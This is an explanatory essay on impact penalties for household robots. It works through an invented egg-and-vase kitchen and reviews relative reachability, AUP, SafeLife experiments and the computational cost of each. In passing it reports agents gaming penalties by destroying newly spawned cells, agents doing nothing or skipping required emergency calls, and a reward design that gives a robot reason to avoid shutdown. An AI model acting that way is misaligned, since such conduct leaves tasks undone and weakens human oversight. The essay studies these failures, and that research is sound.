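An invented kitchen contains three eggs and a vase. Each egg is whole or cracked. The vase is on the left of the counter, on the right, or broken. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 states. The robot can slide the vase back and forth but cannot mend it or uncrack an egg.

The penalty is undiscounted relative reachability with the stepwise baseline. In this kitchen, it equals the number of states that an action makes unreachable, divided by 24. Nothing in the kitchen changes by itself, so inaction rollouts make no difference.

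At the start, the robot can reach all 24 states. Cracking one egg rules out the 12 in which that egg is whole, for a penalty of 12/24, or 0.5. Breaking the vase instead rules out the 16 in which the vase is whole, for a penalty of 16/24, or about 0.67. Sliding the vase to the other side rules out no states, so the penalty is 0. So far, the ranking of the three actions is sensible.

The second egg rules out six more states and the third rules out three. The robot can now reach only three states, all with three cracked eggs, which differ in where the vase is and whether it is whole. Breaking the vase now would rule out two of them, for a penalty of 2/24, or about 0.08. The penalty for breaking it before the cooking began was eight times as large.

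The drop happens because each state describes the whole kitchen. Most states with an intact vase also contained a whole egg, so the robot could no longer reach them once it had cracked the eggs. Breaking the vase afterward therefore puts few additional states out of reach.

Putting the vase in the robot's way before the eggs does not help if the robot plans ahead. Breaking the vase first rules out 16 states, and cracking the three eggs then rules out 4, 2 and 1 more, for a total of 23. Cracking the eggs first rules out 21, and breaking the vase then rules out 2 more, which also makes 23. Since the omelette alone rules out 21, breaking the vase adds only 2/24 to the penalty for breakfast in either order.

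In the 2018 post, Krakovna presents relative reachability as a solution to the "what the hell effect", in which one necessary irreversible act leaves the agent with no reason to avoid others. In this kitchen, the solution becomes less effective with each egg, just as it does with each vase broken on a shelf of vases. After $n$ eggs, the penalty for breaking the vase is $\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 2^{-n}$, which is 0.00016 for a dozen eggs.

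This problem was hard to see in the grid worlds. The coin puzzle in the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues had a task that uses things up, but the version small enough for exact calculation had only two coins. Halving the protection twice still leaves a quarter of it, but a recipe can easily involve ten irreversible steps.

### Choosing λ for an omelette

Suppose the omelette is worth 10 points if the robot takes the safe route and 11 if it takes a shortcut that breaks the vase. The shortcut gains 1 point and adds 2/24 of λ to the penalty, so the robot prefers the safe route only if λ is above 12. The penalty for cooking by the safe route is 21/24 of λ, so cooking that way is worthwhile only if λ is below 11.4. Since λ can't meet both conditions, no value of it makes the robot cook the omelette and spare the vase.

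If the robot only has to carry a cup past the vase, and the shortcut still gains it 1 point, any λ above 1.5 works. A λ that suits one chore can therefore be useless for another, and BEHAVIOR-1K contains a thousand chores.

If the omelette is worth 11 points by the safe route and 12 by the shortcut, the useful values of λ lie between 12 and about 12.6. Lindner and colleagues warn about this problem, citing earlier work by Armstrong and Levinstein, who noted that the useful range can be very small and hard to find safely. A designer who starts with a high λ and lowers it in fixed steps may skip this range. In this kitchen, a designer who tries 17, 15, 13 and 11 gets no omelette from the first three values and a broken vase from the fourth.

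In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues set the penalty weight by a rule that does not require anyone to know about the vase. They try eight values from 0.3 to 1,000 and pick the highest at which the agent still earns its full task reward. The highest of these at which the robot still makes the 11-point omelette is 10, but at that weight it takes the shortcut. A finer search would find a weight at which the robot makes this omelette without taking the shortcut, but no such weight exists for the 10-point omelette.

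A fixed limit can work even when no value of λ does. Lindner and colleagues point out that λ corresponds to an implied constraint, so a designer could state the constraint directly. A limit of 21/24 per breakfast allows the omelette but not the broken vase, whatever the omelette is worth. The limit has to apply to each breakfast separately. If it applied only on average, the robot could take the shortcut on 21 mornings out of 23, skip cooking on the other two, and come out slightly ahead. The designer also has to know beforehand that the recipe needs three eggs.

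Turner and colleagues suggest loosely interpreting λ as how strongly the designer suspects that the task reward is wrong. Under that interpretation, one number is not enough, because a designer can be certain that the eggs should be cracked and still have no idea whether the reward covers everything else on the counter.

The state weights that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018 help a great deal here. Suppose the designer spreads half of the total weight evenly over all 24 states and the other half over the three states in which every egg is cracked. The penalty, before multiplying by λ, is now 0.44 for making the omelette and 0.375 for breaking the vase afterwards. With any λ from about 2.7 to 22.8, the robot makes an omelette worth 10 points and leaves the vase intact. But the extra weight encodes the expectation that the eggs will be used up, so the same robot will be too careless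 with them if the owner asks it to wipe the counter.

Assigning costs to actions can also lead a machine to skip necessary work. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts vision-language models in charge of a robot and networked devices in a simulated house. Every action has a cost, from 1 unit for reading a sensor to 42 for messaging the emergency services. GPT-6 Astra completed 12 of 20 tasks when it could not see the costs and 10 when it could. In one task with visible costs, it left the laundry in the dryer and told the resident instead, calling this "the best inexpensive option". Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model with public weights, completed 11 tasks without seeing the costs and 10 when it could see them. These are single runs and the costs apply to actions rather than changes, so this is weak evidence about λ, but leaving the laundry in the dryer is the kind of failure that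 too high a λ would produce.

### The same kitchen with other measures

A displacement penalty does not weaken as the robot cooks. If the designer leaves the eggs out of the sum, as Ni and colleagues left out the object to be delivered, cracking the eggs has no effect on the penalty for the vase. But the penalty depends only on distance moved, so cracking the vase where it stands adds nothing. At 15 points per metre, a robot that needs the space for a heavy pan loses 7.5 points if it first slides the vase half a metre out of the way, and nothing if it cracks the vase by setting the pan down on top of it.

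BEHAVIOR's logical disarrangement may not help either. *iGibson 2.0* (2021), the paper on the simulator behind the first BEHAVIOR, lists states such as cooked, burnt, frozen, soaked, stained and sliced in its main text, but not broken. A cracked vase still on the counter satisfies the same conditions as an intact one.

This gap is easy to close in a simulator that tracks damage. *Visual Room Rearrangement* (2021), a benchmark in which a robot restores a room to an earlier arrangement, records each object's position, how far open it is, and whether it is broken. A designer could subtract one unit for every newly broken object. If eggs count too, the penalty is three units for the 10-point omelette and one for the vase, whatever the order, and any λ between 1 and 3.3 works. That range shrinks as the recipe uses more eggs and disappears at ten. Relative reachability does worse, failing at three.

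With attainable utility preservation (AUP), the result depends on the auxiliary rewards. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is for arranging flowers, with a value of 10 while the vase is whole and 1 once it is broken. Breaking the vase then adds a penalty of 0.9λ whether or not the robot has cooked, and breaking the eggs adds none. Now suppose the only auxiliary reward is for baking a cake, with a value of 10 while all three eggs are whole and 1 otherwise. Breaking the first egg adds a penalty of 0.9λ and breaking the vase adds none, so whenever the robot cooks, it takes the shortcut.

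Turner and colleagues' random goals, which give each state a score between 0 and 1, work surprisingly well here. A patient robot would go to the highest-scoring state it can reach and stay there. With $n$ reachable states, the highest score averages $n/(n+1)$. Breaking the vase at the start lowers this average from 24/25 to 8/9, a loss of 7 percent. Once the eggs are broken, breaking the vase lowers it from 3/4 to 1/2, a loss of a third. The penalty for breaking the vase therefore rises as the robot cooks, and with many such goals, any λ from 3 to about 42 makes the robot cook the 10-point omelette and spare the vase.

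| Event | Relative reachability | Metres moved, eggs left out | AUP, flowers | AUP, baking | AUP, many random goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First egg cracked | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Second egg cracked | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Third egg cracked | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Vase broken before the eggs | 0.67 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Vase broken after the eggs | 0.08 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.33 |
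| Vase moved half a metre | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

However, random goals give weaker penalties in a fuller kitchen. Adding a cup that can stand in ten places gives the robot ten times as many states. Breaking the vase after the eggs then lowers the average best number only from 30/31 to 10/11, or 6 percent, and λ has to be above 16. A designer who chose a λ of 10 in the bare kitchen would find that it doesn't protect the vase once the cup is added. Relative reachability doesn't have this problem, because the cup multiplies both the lost states and the total by ten. Small boards with one or two objects can't show either effect.

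Lindner and colleagues give an industrial example of a measure that ignores the kind of change. An AI system runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It chooses the reaction that produces the least waste for its output, even if that waste is toxic and another reaction would produce more waste that is harmless. A high λ makes the system shut the plant down, while a low λ risks the toxic release. Similarly, a household robot penalized for the volume it pours down the sink would choose a cup of caustic drain cleaner over a bucket of soapy water. AUP can avoid this if its auxiliary rewards reflect what the designer values, as the flower goal does, but Lindner and colleagues consider specifying those values an open problem.

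### A pan on the stove

So far, the kitchen has changed only when the robot acts. In a real kitchen, some processes continue while the robot does nothing, so the choice of baseline matters. One baseline still in use is stepwise inaction, which *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts partly because an agent that does nothing incurs no penalty.

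Doing nothing is a poor default for a robot near a hot stove. In one of ElMallah and colleagues' tasks, a pan of oil catches fire 170 seconds after the smoke alarm unless someone switches off the burner, and it then burns for the rest of the episode. A BEHAVIOR robot acts 30 times a second, so 170 seconds is 5,100 steps.

A robot that lights a burner and forgets it should incur a penalty for the fire. The nine-step rollouts that Turner and colleagues used would end before the fire started, because they would cover less than a third of a second. The rollouts in the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues average over the whole future, but with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, everything after step 5,100, including the fire, has a combined weight of less than $10^{-22}$. The discount factor would have to be about 0.9999 for the fire to receive more than half of the weight.

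Long rollouts create the opposite problem. They simulate the robot doing nothing after its current action, so every burner it lights ends in a fire, even one it plans to switch off in five minutes. Lindner and colleagues compare this to judging a jump without letting the agent plan its landing. As with the open front door, once the burner is on, the robot incurs no further penalty for letting the damage happen. AUP makes this worse because it penalizes gains in the auxiliary values as well as losses. Switching off the burner leaves those values very different from what they would be after a fire, so the robot incurs a large penalty for preventing the fire.

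The plain inaction baseline does better if the stove was off when the robot started. A lit burner then counts as a change from the kitchen where nobody lit it, so the robot has a reason to switch it off. The baseline fails if somebody hands the robot a pan that is already hot and leaves the room. Lindner and colleagues describe the same difficulty when a machine takes over a car that a person is driving.

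They suggest two solutions. An expert could write a safe default policy by hand, which in a kitchen might mean switching off anything hot and putting down anything heavy before standing still. They warn that this takes time and is not always feasible. Alternatively, the rollouts could follow the robot's current policy instead of inaction. The robot would then incur little penalty for lighting the stove if it reliably returns to it, but would incur the penalty for a fire if it wanders off.

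Scoring can also miss effects that appear after the episode ends. Ni and colleagues add up displacement at the last step, and BEHAVIOR stops checking its goal predicates when the episode ends, so a robot that finishes with the burner on can get a perfect score from both. In two of their tasks, the heating pan and a water leak, ElMallah and colleagues avoid this by running the simulation after the agent stops. An agent that leaves the pan heating fails when the pan ignites. Other household benchmarks could do the same. At the 36 steps a second that Srivastava and colleagues measured, the extra 5,100 steps would take less than two and a half minutes per episode.

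### People in the kitchen

In another of ElMallah and colleagues' tasks, a resident frying food sets off the same smoke alarm. The agent fails if it switches off the stove, since that interrupts the meal, whereas in the task with the untended pan it fails if it leaves the stove on.

None of the measures separates these two cases correctly. Switching off a burner is easy to reverse, so undiscounted relative reachability gives no penalty in either case. Displacement gives none because nothing moves. Logical disarrangement counts one changed fact in both cases. AUP with long rollouts could even penalize the rescue more heavily, because the rescue prevents the larger change. The relevant difference is that in one case somebody is standing at the stove and wants it on. The sushi world also tests interference, but there the robot removes the dish for good, whereas a household can object just as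 strongly to an interruption that takes a second to undo.

Current models often misjudge which changes a task calls for. Of 122 failed episodes across six models, 42 included a forbidden intervention and 16 lacked a required one. GPT-6 Astra switched off the stove or the water within a second in all eight episodes in which the alarm was harmless or faulty. In the frying task, it did this about 15 seconds before identifying the resident. Caution alone doesn't solve the problem. Gemma 4 31B made no forbidden interventions in the main test, but it made only one of the 20 emergency calls it should have made in that house. None of these models had an impact penalty, so the results don't measure how well one would work. They do show that it is important to look at the scene before deciding which changes are wanted.

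People also respond to what the robot does. Suppose the robot clears newspapers off the dining table, and somebody then lays the table for dinner. If the robot had done nothing all day, the newspapers would still be there and nobody would have laid the table. Under the plain inaction baseline, the plates and glasses count as changes caused by the robot, and it can reduce its penalty by putting them away. Turner and colleagues intended the stepwise baseline to allow for such responses.

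The stepwise baseline has its own difficulty in a busy home, because almost anything the robot does changes what people do next. If it rolls down the hall, someone waits for it to pass, reaches the kitchen later and finds the toast burnt. Lindner and colleagues argue that in surroundings this sensitive, a high λ stops the robot from acting at all, and a low λ fails to prevent real damage. The problem grows as the robot gets better at predicting consequences, because it is then penalized for more of them.

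One remedy is to describe the home more coarsely. BDDL already does this, since "the cup is on the table" stays true when someone nudges the cup. But a description coarse enough to omit trivial differences may also omit a crack in the vase.

Lindner and colleagues take another remedy from Armstrong and Levinstein, which is to compare probabilities instead of single histories, averaging over everything the robot does not control. In 2021 they knew of no method that did this. Averaging also causes a problem in an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, in which a visitor knocks over a vase one time in ten. A robot could keep every visitor away from the vase but break it on one visit in ten. The probability of a broken vase would be the same as without the robot, so the robot would incur no penalty for breaking it. Comparing the same visit with and without the robot would reveal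 the robot's effect, but that comparison is again sensitive to small disturbances.

### When to put things back

Suppose a stool blocks the bin in the soda-can chore. The robot moves the stool, bins the cans and has time left. With the starting-state or plain inaction baseline, it can reduce a displacement penalty by putting the stool back, which the owner would like, but also by returning the cans to the living-room floor. Ni and colleagues' solution is to leave the cans out of the penalty.

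The 2020 paper proposes rewarding the robot for the finished state, so that undoing the chore loses the reward. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent undoing may also be large enough to make the robot ignore harm. A robot that earns points for as long as the soup is hot might keep the burner on until the pot boils dry. They add that some tasks have no finished state, which in a home would include keeping the floor clear during a party. A robot that keeps earning points after finishing also has a reason to avoid being switched off.

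A designer could use BEHAVIOR's goal predicates to avoid most of this. The simulator checks them throughout the episode, but the designer could reward the robot only for those that are true at the end. A robot that returned the cans would get no reward, and it would gain nothing by staying on afterwards. A family's robot doesn't work in episodes, so its designer would have to decide when each chore is over.

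The age of a change also matters. Naiff and Goel argue that undoing a recent, temporary change is often desirable and rarely does much harm, but undoing an old one can do serious damage because people may have made decisions that rely on it. The stool should go back within minutes. If the robot moved a bookcase last month and somebody has since put a cot in the empty space, the bookcase should stay where it is. As a compromise, they suggest that the robot plan over a limited period and compare the result with doing nothing for that period only. It then has a reason to close a cupboard it has just opened, but no reason to reverse last month's changes.

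Lindner and colleagues also sketch a causal version. The designer draws a graph of what causes what, protects everything that follows from the goal and lets the robot undo the rest. A clear living-room floor follows from the cans being in the bin, so the robot must leave it clear. The stool's new position helped bring about the goal but does not follow from it, so the robot may move the stool back. A BDDL definition supplies the goal for such a graph but not the causal links, which must come from another source.

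### The best replies

Supporters of preserving options can object that the egg-and-vase kitchen is unrealistic because real households can buy more eggs. If the robot can order them, cracking an egg no longer puts any state out of reach. Making the omelette then has no penalty, and breaking an irreplaceable vase has a penalty of 0.67 whether it happens before or after cooking, so any λ above 1.5 works. This objection is strong, and it means that a simulated kitchen without restocking makes relative reachability look worse than it would be in a real one.

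It requires a measure that barely discounts the future. A delivery that takes an hour takes 108,000 steps at BEHAVIOR's rate, so a discount factor of 0.99 gives the new eggs effectively no weight. But an undiscounted measure gives no penalty for breaking the vase if the shop sells the same one. To fix this, the 2018 paper suggests extending the measure to include the cost of reaching a state, such as the price of a new vase.

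Designers who count changes directly can compare the robot's changes with a person's. Srivastava and colleagues divide the robot's total disarrangement by a human demonstrator's on the same chore. A designer could go further and compare the changes object by object. If the robot and the demonstrator both crack three eggs, but only the robot breaks the vase, the eggs cancel out and only the vase remains, however long the recipe. This method needs a demonstration of every chore, a measure that registers breakage, and some tolerance for different ways of working, since another demonstrator might have slid the vase aside first.

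Anyone who thinks the robot should learn what people mind would expect these difficulties, because whether a broken egg is a side effect depends on what somebody wanted for breakfast. Lindner and colleagues suggest a use for impact measures that fits this view. When the penalty is large, the robot could ask a person instead of subtracting the penalty from the reward. The choice of measure would still matter. A robot that asked whenever relative reachability exceeded 0.3 would check with its owner before cracking the first egg, which scores 0.5, but would break the vase, which scores 0.08, without asking. A robot that compared its effect on each object with a demonstrator's would crack the eggs without asking and check before breaking the vase.

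## Can the measures be computed beyond small grids?

The kitchen with three eggs and a vase has 24 states, few enough to work through by hand. The simulated home that Srivastava and colleagues timed has 216 objects. If each object could be in only two places, the home would have about $10^{65}$ states.

Relative reachability needs a reachability value for every ordered pair of states, which means 576 values for the kitchen and about $10^{130}$ for the home. In the 2018 grid worlds, Krakovna and colleagues computed these values while the agent explored. Their program first treated every state as unreachable from every other. After each move, it updated the shortest known route between every pair of states that the move connected. They call the exact measure "not tractable" for anything more complex than a gridworld.

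This bookkeeping assumes that a move that worked once will always work. If a robot dropped a cup and it happened to land upright on the shelf below, the program would from then on treat dropping the cup as a reliable way to shelve it. The shortcut that Krakovna and colleagues used for inaction rollouts also requires a world without chance events, which is why they didn't test the stepwise baseline in their off-switch world. They also relied on a perfect model of each world to find out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

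One proposal for scaling relative reachability is to replace the full list of states with a representative set and have the agent learn a separate policy for reaching each one. This would bring the measure close to attainable utility preservation (AUP), which needs one value function for each auxiliary reward and no calculations over pairs of states. A table could hold these values in the small worlds used in 2019, and a neural network can estimate them in larger worlds, including for states the agent has never visited.

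In its simplest form, AUP doesn't need a simulator for the baseline either. Doing nothing is one of the robot's actions, so the network can estimate its value as it does for any other action. Computing the penalty then takes two value estimates per auxiliary goal at each step.

### A larger board that changes by itself

The one large step up from the small grids was SafeLife, a game from the nonprofit Partnership on AI. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) bases the game on Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell on a board is either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three of the eight cells around it are alive, and a live cell dies if fewer than two or more than three are. Removing a single live cell can therefore make a whole pattern collapse.

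The agent walks around the board and can add or remove live cells next to it. It earns points for building patterns on blue squares or for removing red cells. Green patterns earn it nothing, and many are fragile, so a careless agent destroys them on its way. Some levels contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed on all of them by memorising one board.

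To score side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley compare the board after the agent has played with the board as it would have been if the agent had never acted. Both boards may still be changing, so they run each one for another 1,000 steps and record how often each square is alive. They then calculate the least work it would take to turn one set of frequencies into the other, as if shifting piles of earth. Moving one live cell by $k$ squares costs

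$$\tanh(k/5)$$

which is about 0.20 for one square and 0.76 for five, and never exceeds 1. A cell that disappears altogether costs 1.

Wainwright and Eckersley insist that this score is for testing only. An agent trained on it would learn to spare green cells, which is much easier than learning to avoid side effects that nobody specified. Agents with no penalty caused 30 to 50 percent fewer side effects after the first part of training, as they learned to focus on their goals. After that, they kept getting better at the task without getting any safer.

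A penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state helped on still boards, though safety remained poor. On boards with spawners, the penalty backfired because the agents destroyed newly produced yellow cells to bring the board closer to its starting state, which is another example of interference. Larger penalties led the agents to do nothing.

### AUP with one learned goal

Turner and colleagues tried AUP on four SafeLife tasks in 2020. Their earlier method gave every state its own random score, but a network would need an enormous amount of practice to learn values for such scores on a board with billions of states. They instead derived a single auxiliary reward from pictures of the game.

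The agent first acts at random for 100,000 steps while the program saves images of the board. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, learns to reduce each image to one number. That number is the auxiliary reward, and nobody chooses what it represents. Over the next million steps, another network learns how much of this reward the agent could collect after each action. The agent then trains on its task with the AUP penalty, for 3.9 million steps in the standard setup.

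During this last stage, λ rises from 0.001 to 0.1. Turner and colleagues explain that a large penalty at the start would leave the agent no time to adapt, so it would do nothing. Ni and colleagues' two-stage training in the kitchens addresses the same problem.

Turner and colleagues compared AUP with PPO and DQN, two standard learning methods, without a penalty. They also tested a penalty on change from the starting state, and a version of AUP whose auxiliary reward was a random formula applied to a shrunken image. The table compares AUP with PPO, which used the same learning algorithm without the penalty. The last column compares the starting-state penalty with AUP.

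| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward, compared with PPO's | Starting-state penalty, compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | higher | also few side effects, less reward |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about equal | far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower | fewer side effects, less reward |
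| Build patterns among spawners | 39% | 111% | usually no reward at all |

AUP eliminated only a quarter of the side effects when the agent had to remove red cells, its worst result on that measure. It did worst on reward when the agent had to build among more green cells, where its episodes averaged about 780 steps, compared with 472 for PPO.

The last column matters most for homes. On the three boards where nothing moves by itself, counting changed cells prevented side effects about as well as AUP or better. Turner and colleagues point out that this count closely tracks the hidden score on such boards. AUP earned more reward there, because it hardly penalises an agent for pushing a crate that it can push back. On the board with spawners, AUP clearly did better than the count. A kitchen with a family in it is more like that board, but a simulated kitchen without people resembles the still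 boards, so these results give little reason to expect AUP to beat a displacement penalty in that simulation.

The 27.8 percent figure also somewhat overstates AUP's advantage. In a second experiment on the same task, with the same settings and three randomly generated sets of levels, AUP earned 98 percent of PPO's reward but caused just over half as many side effects. Results varied a good deal depending on which levels were generated. In the main comparison, Turner and colleagues also tested the agents on the same eight boards used for training. When they gave the agents a new board in every episode, side effects increased, but every AUP setting still caused fewer than PPO.

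One auxiliary goal worked well, but four or eight worked poorly, which surprised Turner and colleagues because additional goals had helped in 2019. The random formula also did little on the still boards, although it cut side effects by 48 percent among the spawners. So the choice of goal matters, and nobody has a rule for finding a good one. The computing time was manageable, since a run with AUP took 8 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 6 for PPO.

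A follow-up looked for a way to reuse what an agent had learned about side effects. Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, train a "safe agent" whose only reward comes from SafeLife's own measure of side effects. A second agent learns the task, and its training objective includes an extra term:

$$\text{loss}=\text{task loss}+\beta\cdot\text{distance}(P_{\text{task}},P_{\text{safe}})$$

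Here $P_{\text{task}}$ and $P_{\text{safe}}$ are the probabilities that the two agents give to each action, and $\beta$ sets how closely the task agent must follow the safe one. A safe agent trained on one task could guide agents on other tasks without further training. This method was competitive with the usual one of subtracting a penalty from the reward, though its results depended strongly on $\beta$.

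For a household robot, a researcher could compute a measure that takes a lot of computation just once, to train the safe agent, and then use that agent for every chore. But Miret and colleagues used the side-effect signal that SafeLife provides, and a home has no such signal until somebody defines one.

### What changes in a house

A cup can stand anywhere on a table, so a simulated home has no finite list of states and the robot practically never returns to exactly the same one. Relative reachability therefore needs a tolerance, such as counting the cup as back in place when it is within two centimetres. Wainwright and Eckersley warn of a similar problem even in SafeLife, where reachability measures have trouble with random levels because nearly every state the agent visits is unique.

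The robot also sees little of the house. In SafeLife, the agent sees nearly the whole level, because its window is 25 by 25 squares and the benchmark levels are 26 by 26. During evaluation, the 2026 rules of the BEHAVIOR Challenge limit the robot to its cameras, including depth images, and the sensors in its own body. During training, a value network could still use the simulator's exact object positions, as a displacement penalty can.

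More objects make it harder to choose auxiliary goals. If an autoencoder reduces pictures of a whole house to a single number, that number will probably reflect whatever changes the picture most, such as which room the robot is in, and a broken vase may hardly affect it. Results from SafeLife give some support for this worry. Agents using a one-number encoding earned less reward as the number of boards grew, and Turner and colleagues suspect that one number could not represent so many boards.

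Goals that people understand, such as arranging flowers, would avoid this problem but create another. In practice, a network learns the value of each goal from an agent's own attempts. If a robot always fails to arrange flowers, the network will learn that the goal has zero value whether the vase is whole or broken, so the robot will incur no penalty for breaking it. This is a realistic concern, since the learned policy in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* scored zero on 8 of the 100 chores.

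Long episodes weaken a guarantee that makes AUP attractive. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states are within $k$ steps of each other in both directions, no auxiliary value can differ between them by more than a fraction

$$1-\gamma^k$$

of its maximum. Their SafeLife agents used a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.97. If the agent can push a crate back in ten steps, the change is at most 26 percent of the maximum. A household robot that acts 30 times a second and needs 20 seconds to return a chair takes 600 steps, and the limit is then practically 100 percent. The guarantee no longer distinguishes moving a chair from breaking a vase.

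Raising $\gamma$ to 0.9999 lowers the limit for the chair to about 6 percent, but the network must then predict rewards about 10,000 steps ahead, compared with about 33 in SafeLife. Letting the robot choose among longer actions, such as "pick up the chair", would shorten the episode but would also hide the small movements that knock things over.

### The cost of simulating inaction

AUP can use a network to estimate the value of doing nothing, but it failed the off-switch test in 2019 when it was run without inaction rollouts. Relative reachability with the stepwise baseline needs these rollouts too. In a simulator, a researcher can produce them by saving the state of the home, letting the robot stand still for a while, and restoring the saved state.

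The 20,000 human demonstrations for the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge contain 211 million frames, or about 10,550 steps each. That is almost six minutes at 30 steps a second. Suppose the simulator branches off at every step and runs for ten seconds, or 300 steps, with the robot idle. One branch per step is enough, because the branch that starts after one action also shows what happens if the robot skips the next. The total is

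$$10{,}550\times 300\approx 3.2\text{ million steps}$$

The organisers measured 20.62 steps a second on a fast desktop computer with full-resolution colour images. At that speed, the branches for one chore take about 43 hours, compared with less than nine minutes for the chore itself. Scoring 100 chores ten times each would take nearly five years on one such computer. Training would also be slow, because five million training steps, the usual number in SafeLife, would need 1.5 billion branch steps.

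Ten seconds is also short. It would capture a cup rolling off a table but miss the pan of oil that catches fire after 170 seconds.

Restoring the saved states also takes time. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* reports that restoring a scene before each evaluation run takes about 10 seconds. Without this step, opened appliances and moved furniture could carry over from one run to the next. If every branch took as long to restore, this would add 29 hours per chore.

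The amount of computation depends heavily on the baseline. The plain inaction baseline needs only one idle run per episode, which lasts as long as the chore, and the starting-state baseline needs no extra simulation. Much of the computation therefore comes from the stepwise baseline, which did best in the grid worlds.

The easiest way to reduce computation is to branch less often. The *One Policy* team already saves the full scene every 30 steps, so a researcher could branch once a second, and each penalty would cover a second of movement instead of a thirtieth of a second. The team also divided its 100 chores into 413 stages, about four per chore, and branching once per stage would take almost no computation. But a penalty for a whole stage gives the robot little information about which of its movements broke the vase.

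Running simulators in parallel also helps. Six simulators on the team's graphics processor ran a combined 33 steps a second. *Habitat 2.0* is far faster, at 1,200 steps a second, each covering a thirtieth of a simulated second. *ManiSkill-HAB* (2024), a benchmark for tidying homes, runs many scenes at once on a graphics processor and reaches about 4,300 steps a second. The table applies these speeds to the same average chore and excludes the time spent restoring states.

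| Method | Extra steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Branch at every step, BEHAVIOR | 3.2 million | 43 hours |
| Same, six simulators on one processor | 3.2 million | 27 hours |
| Same, at the speed of *Habitat 2.0* | 3.2 million | 44 minutes |
| Same, at the speed of *ManiSkill-HAB* | 3.2 million | 12 minutes |
| Branch once a second, BEHAVIOR | 105,500 | 85 minutes |
| Branch once a stage, BEHAVIOR | about 1,240 | 1 minute |
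| One idle run, BEHAVIOR | 10,550 | 9 minutes |

These speeds come from different computers and scenes, so the comparison is rough. The faster simulators also simulate less. The physics in *Habitat 2.0* covers rigid objects, so an idle branch there could include a falling cup but not a burning pan.

A learned world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next, could replace the simulator in the branches. Wainwright and Eckersley suggest this for SafeLife because they consider a full simulation appropriate for scoring an agent but not for training one. But the model has to predict accidents correctly. If its training data contain few falling vases, it may predict that a vase on the edge of a table will not fall, and the robot would incur no penalty for leaving it there.

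### False impact

All these comparisons assume that two branches differ only because of the robot's actions. According to the BEHAVIOR Challenge rules, the simulator can be nondeterministic, so the same policy may produce different results on the same task instance. A common cause in simulators of this kind is that a graphics processor adds forces in a varying order, which changes the rounding. The differences are tiny at first, but they can determine whether a badly stacked plate stays up.

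An impact penalty attributes such differences to the robot. If each of 216 objects ended up half a millimetre (an invented figure) from its position in the other branch, the differences would add up to 10.8 centimetres, or 1.6 points at the 15 points per metre that Ni and colleagues used. If the program made this comparison at every step of an average chore, the robot would lose about 17,000 points without touching anything, compared with 270 for carrying three soda cans to the bin.

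The errors don't cancel out over time, because a distance can't be negative, and neither can the penalties in relative reachability and AUP. A false penalty that was the same for every action wouldn't affect which action is best at a given step, but it would still give the robot a reason to end the episode early, as Ni and colleagues' robots did when they trained with a penalty from the start. In SafeLife's random levels, the starting-state penalty discouraged agents from starting new episodes, and its apparent randomness drowned out the reward for the task.

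Errors in a learned value network have a similar effect. One action lasts a thirtieth of a second, so its true effect on an auxiliary value is usually tiny, and the network's error can easily be larger. Branching once a second helps here too, because a second of movement has a larger effect.

Averaging over many runs reduces the noise. SafeLife's score averages 1,000 samples, but an agent that touches no yellow cells still receives about 0.1 for disturbing them. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

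Wainwright and Eckersley can take all their samples from one long run, because patterns on a SafeLife board either settle down or keep changing in much the same way. But in a kitchen, a fallen plate stays on the floor, so each sample needs a fresh start from the saved state. Repeating every once-a-second branch 20 times would take 28 hours instead of 85 minutes.

A remedy that takes less computation is to ignore small movements, as Li and colleagues do in RoboPRO, where the limit is one centimetre per object. This removes the half-millimetre differences, but it doesn't help when a plate falls in only one branch. For such cases, a researcher could run two idle branches from the same state. Any difference between them must come from the simulator, so its size gives an estimate of how much false impact to expect at that moment.

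### The missing household test

Literature searches up to December 2026 found no experiment running relative reachability or AUP in BEHAVIOR, Habitat or AI2-THOR, or on a robot arm, though they may have missed one. Some recent work on reversibility still uses very small worlds. *Learning to Undo* (2025) estimates, for each action in each state, how likely the agent is to return to that state within a fixed number of steps, and adds a way to undo a bad move. Its test worlds have 48 and 500 states.

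The closest related work on a robot arm is *REVERSAL-BENCH*, by Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) of Apple. It studies robots that have to keep learning without anybody resetting the scene. In one simulated task, an arm pushes a cube near the edge of a table, and if the cube falls off, the arm can't reach it again. To label a state as recoverable or not, the program saves the state, tries a set of recovery routines and then restores it. Shaik and Venkataraman describe the labels as conservative, but a failed search doesn't prove that recovery is impossible, so some labels may be too pessimistic.

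They then train a network to estimate whether the arm can still get back to one of its normal starting states. This is essentially the unreachability measure from the grid worlds, with a group of starting states instead of one. On the cube task, given one state that led to a fall and one that did not, the network ranked them correctly at least 97 percent of the time at all but the easiest setting.

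A network can learn reachability on a simulated arm, at least for one kind of target, but relative reachability would need such estimates for many representative states. The cube task also shows that a warning can come too late. At the hardest reported setting, the cube ended up on the floor about 95 percent of the time, with or without a safety system that acted on the estimates, because the arm couldn't reach around the sliding cube to stop it.

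Shaik and Venkataraman also tested whether camera images contain enough information to judge recoverability. Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, did little better than chance when they asked it directly. A simple classifier that used the model's internal representation of the same images ranked pairs of states correctly more than 95 percent of the time. But detectors trained on one family of tasks failed on others, and a household robot would need one that works across many chores.

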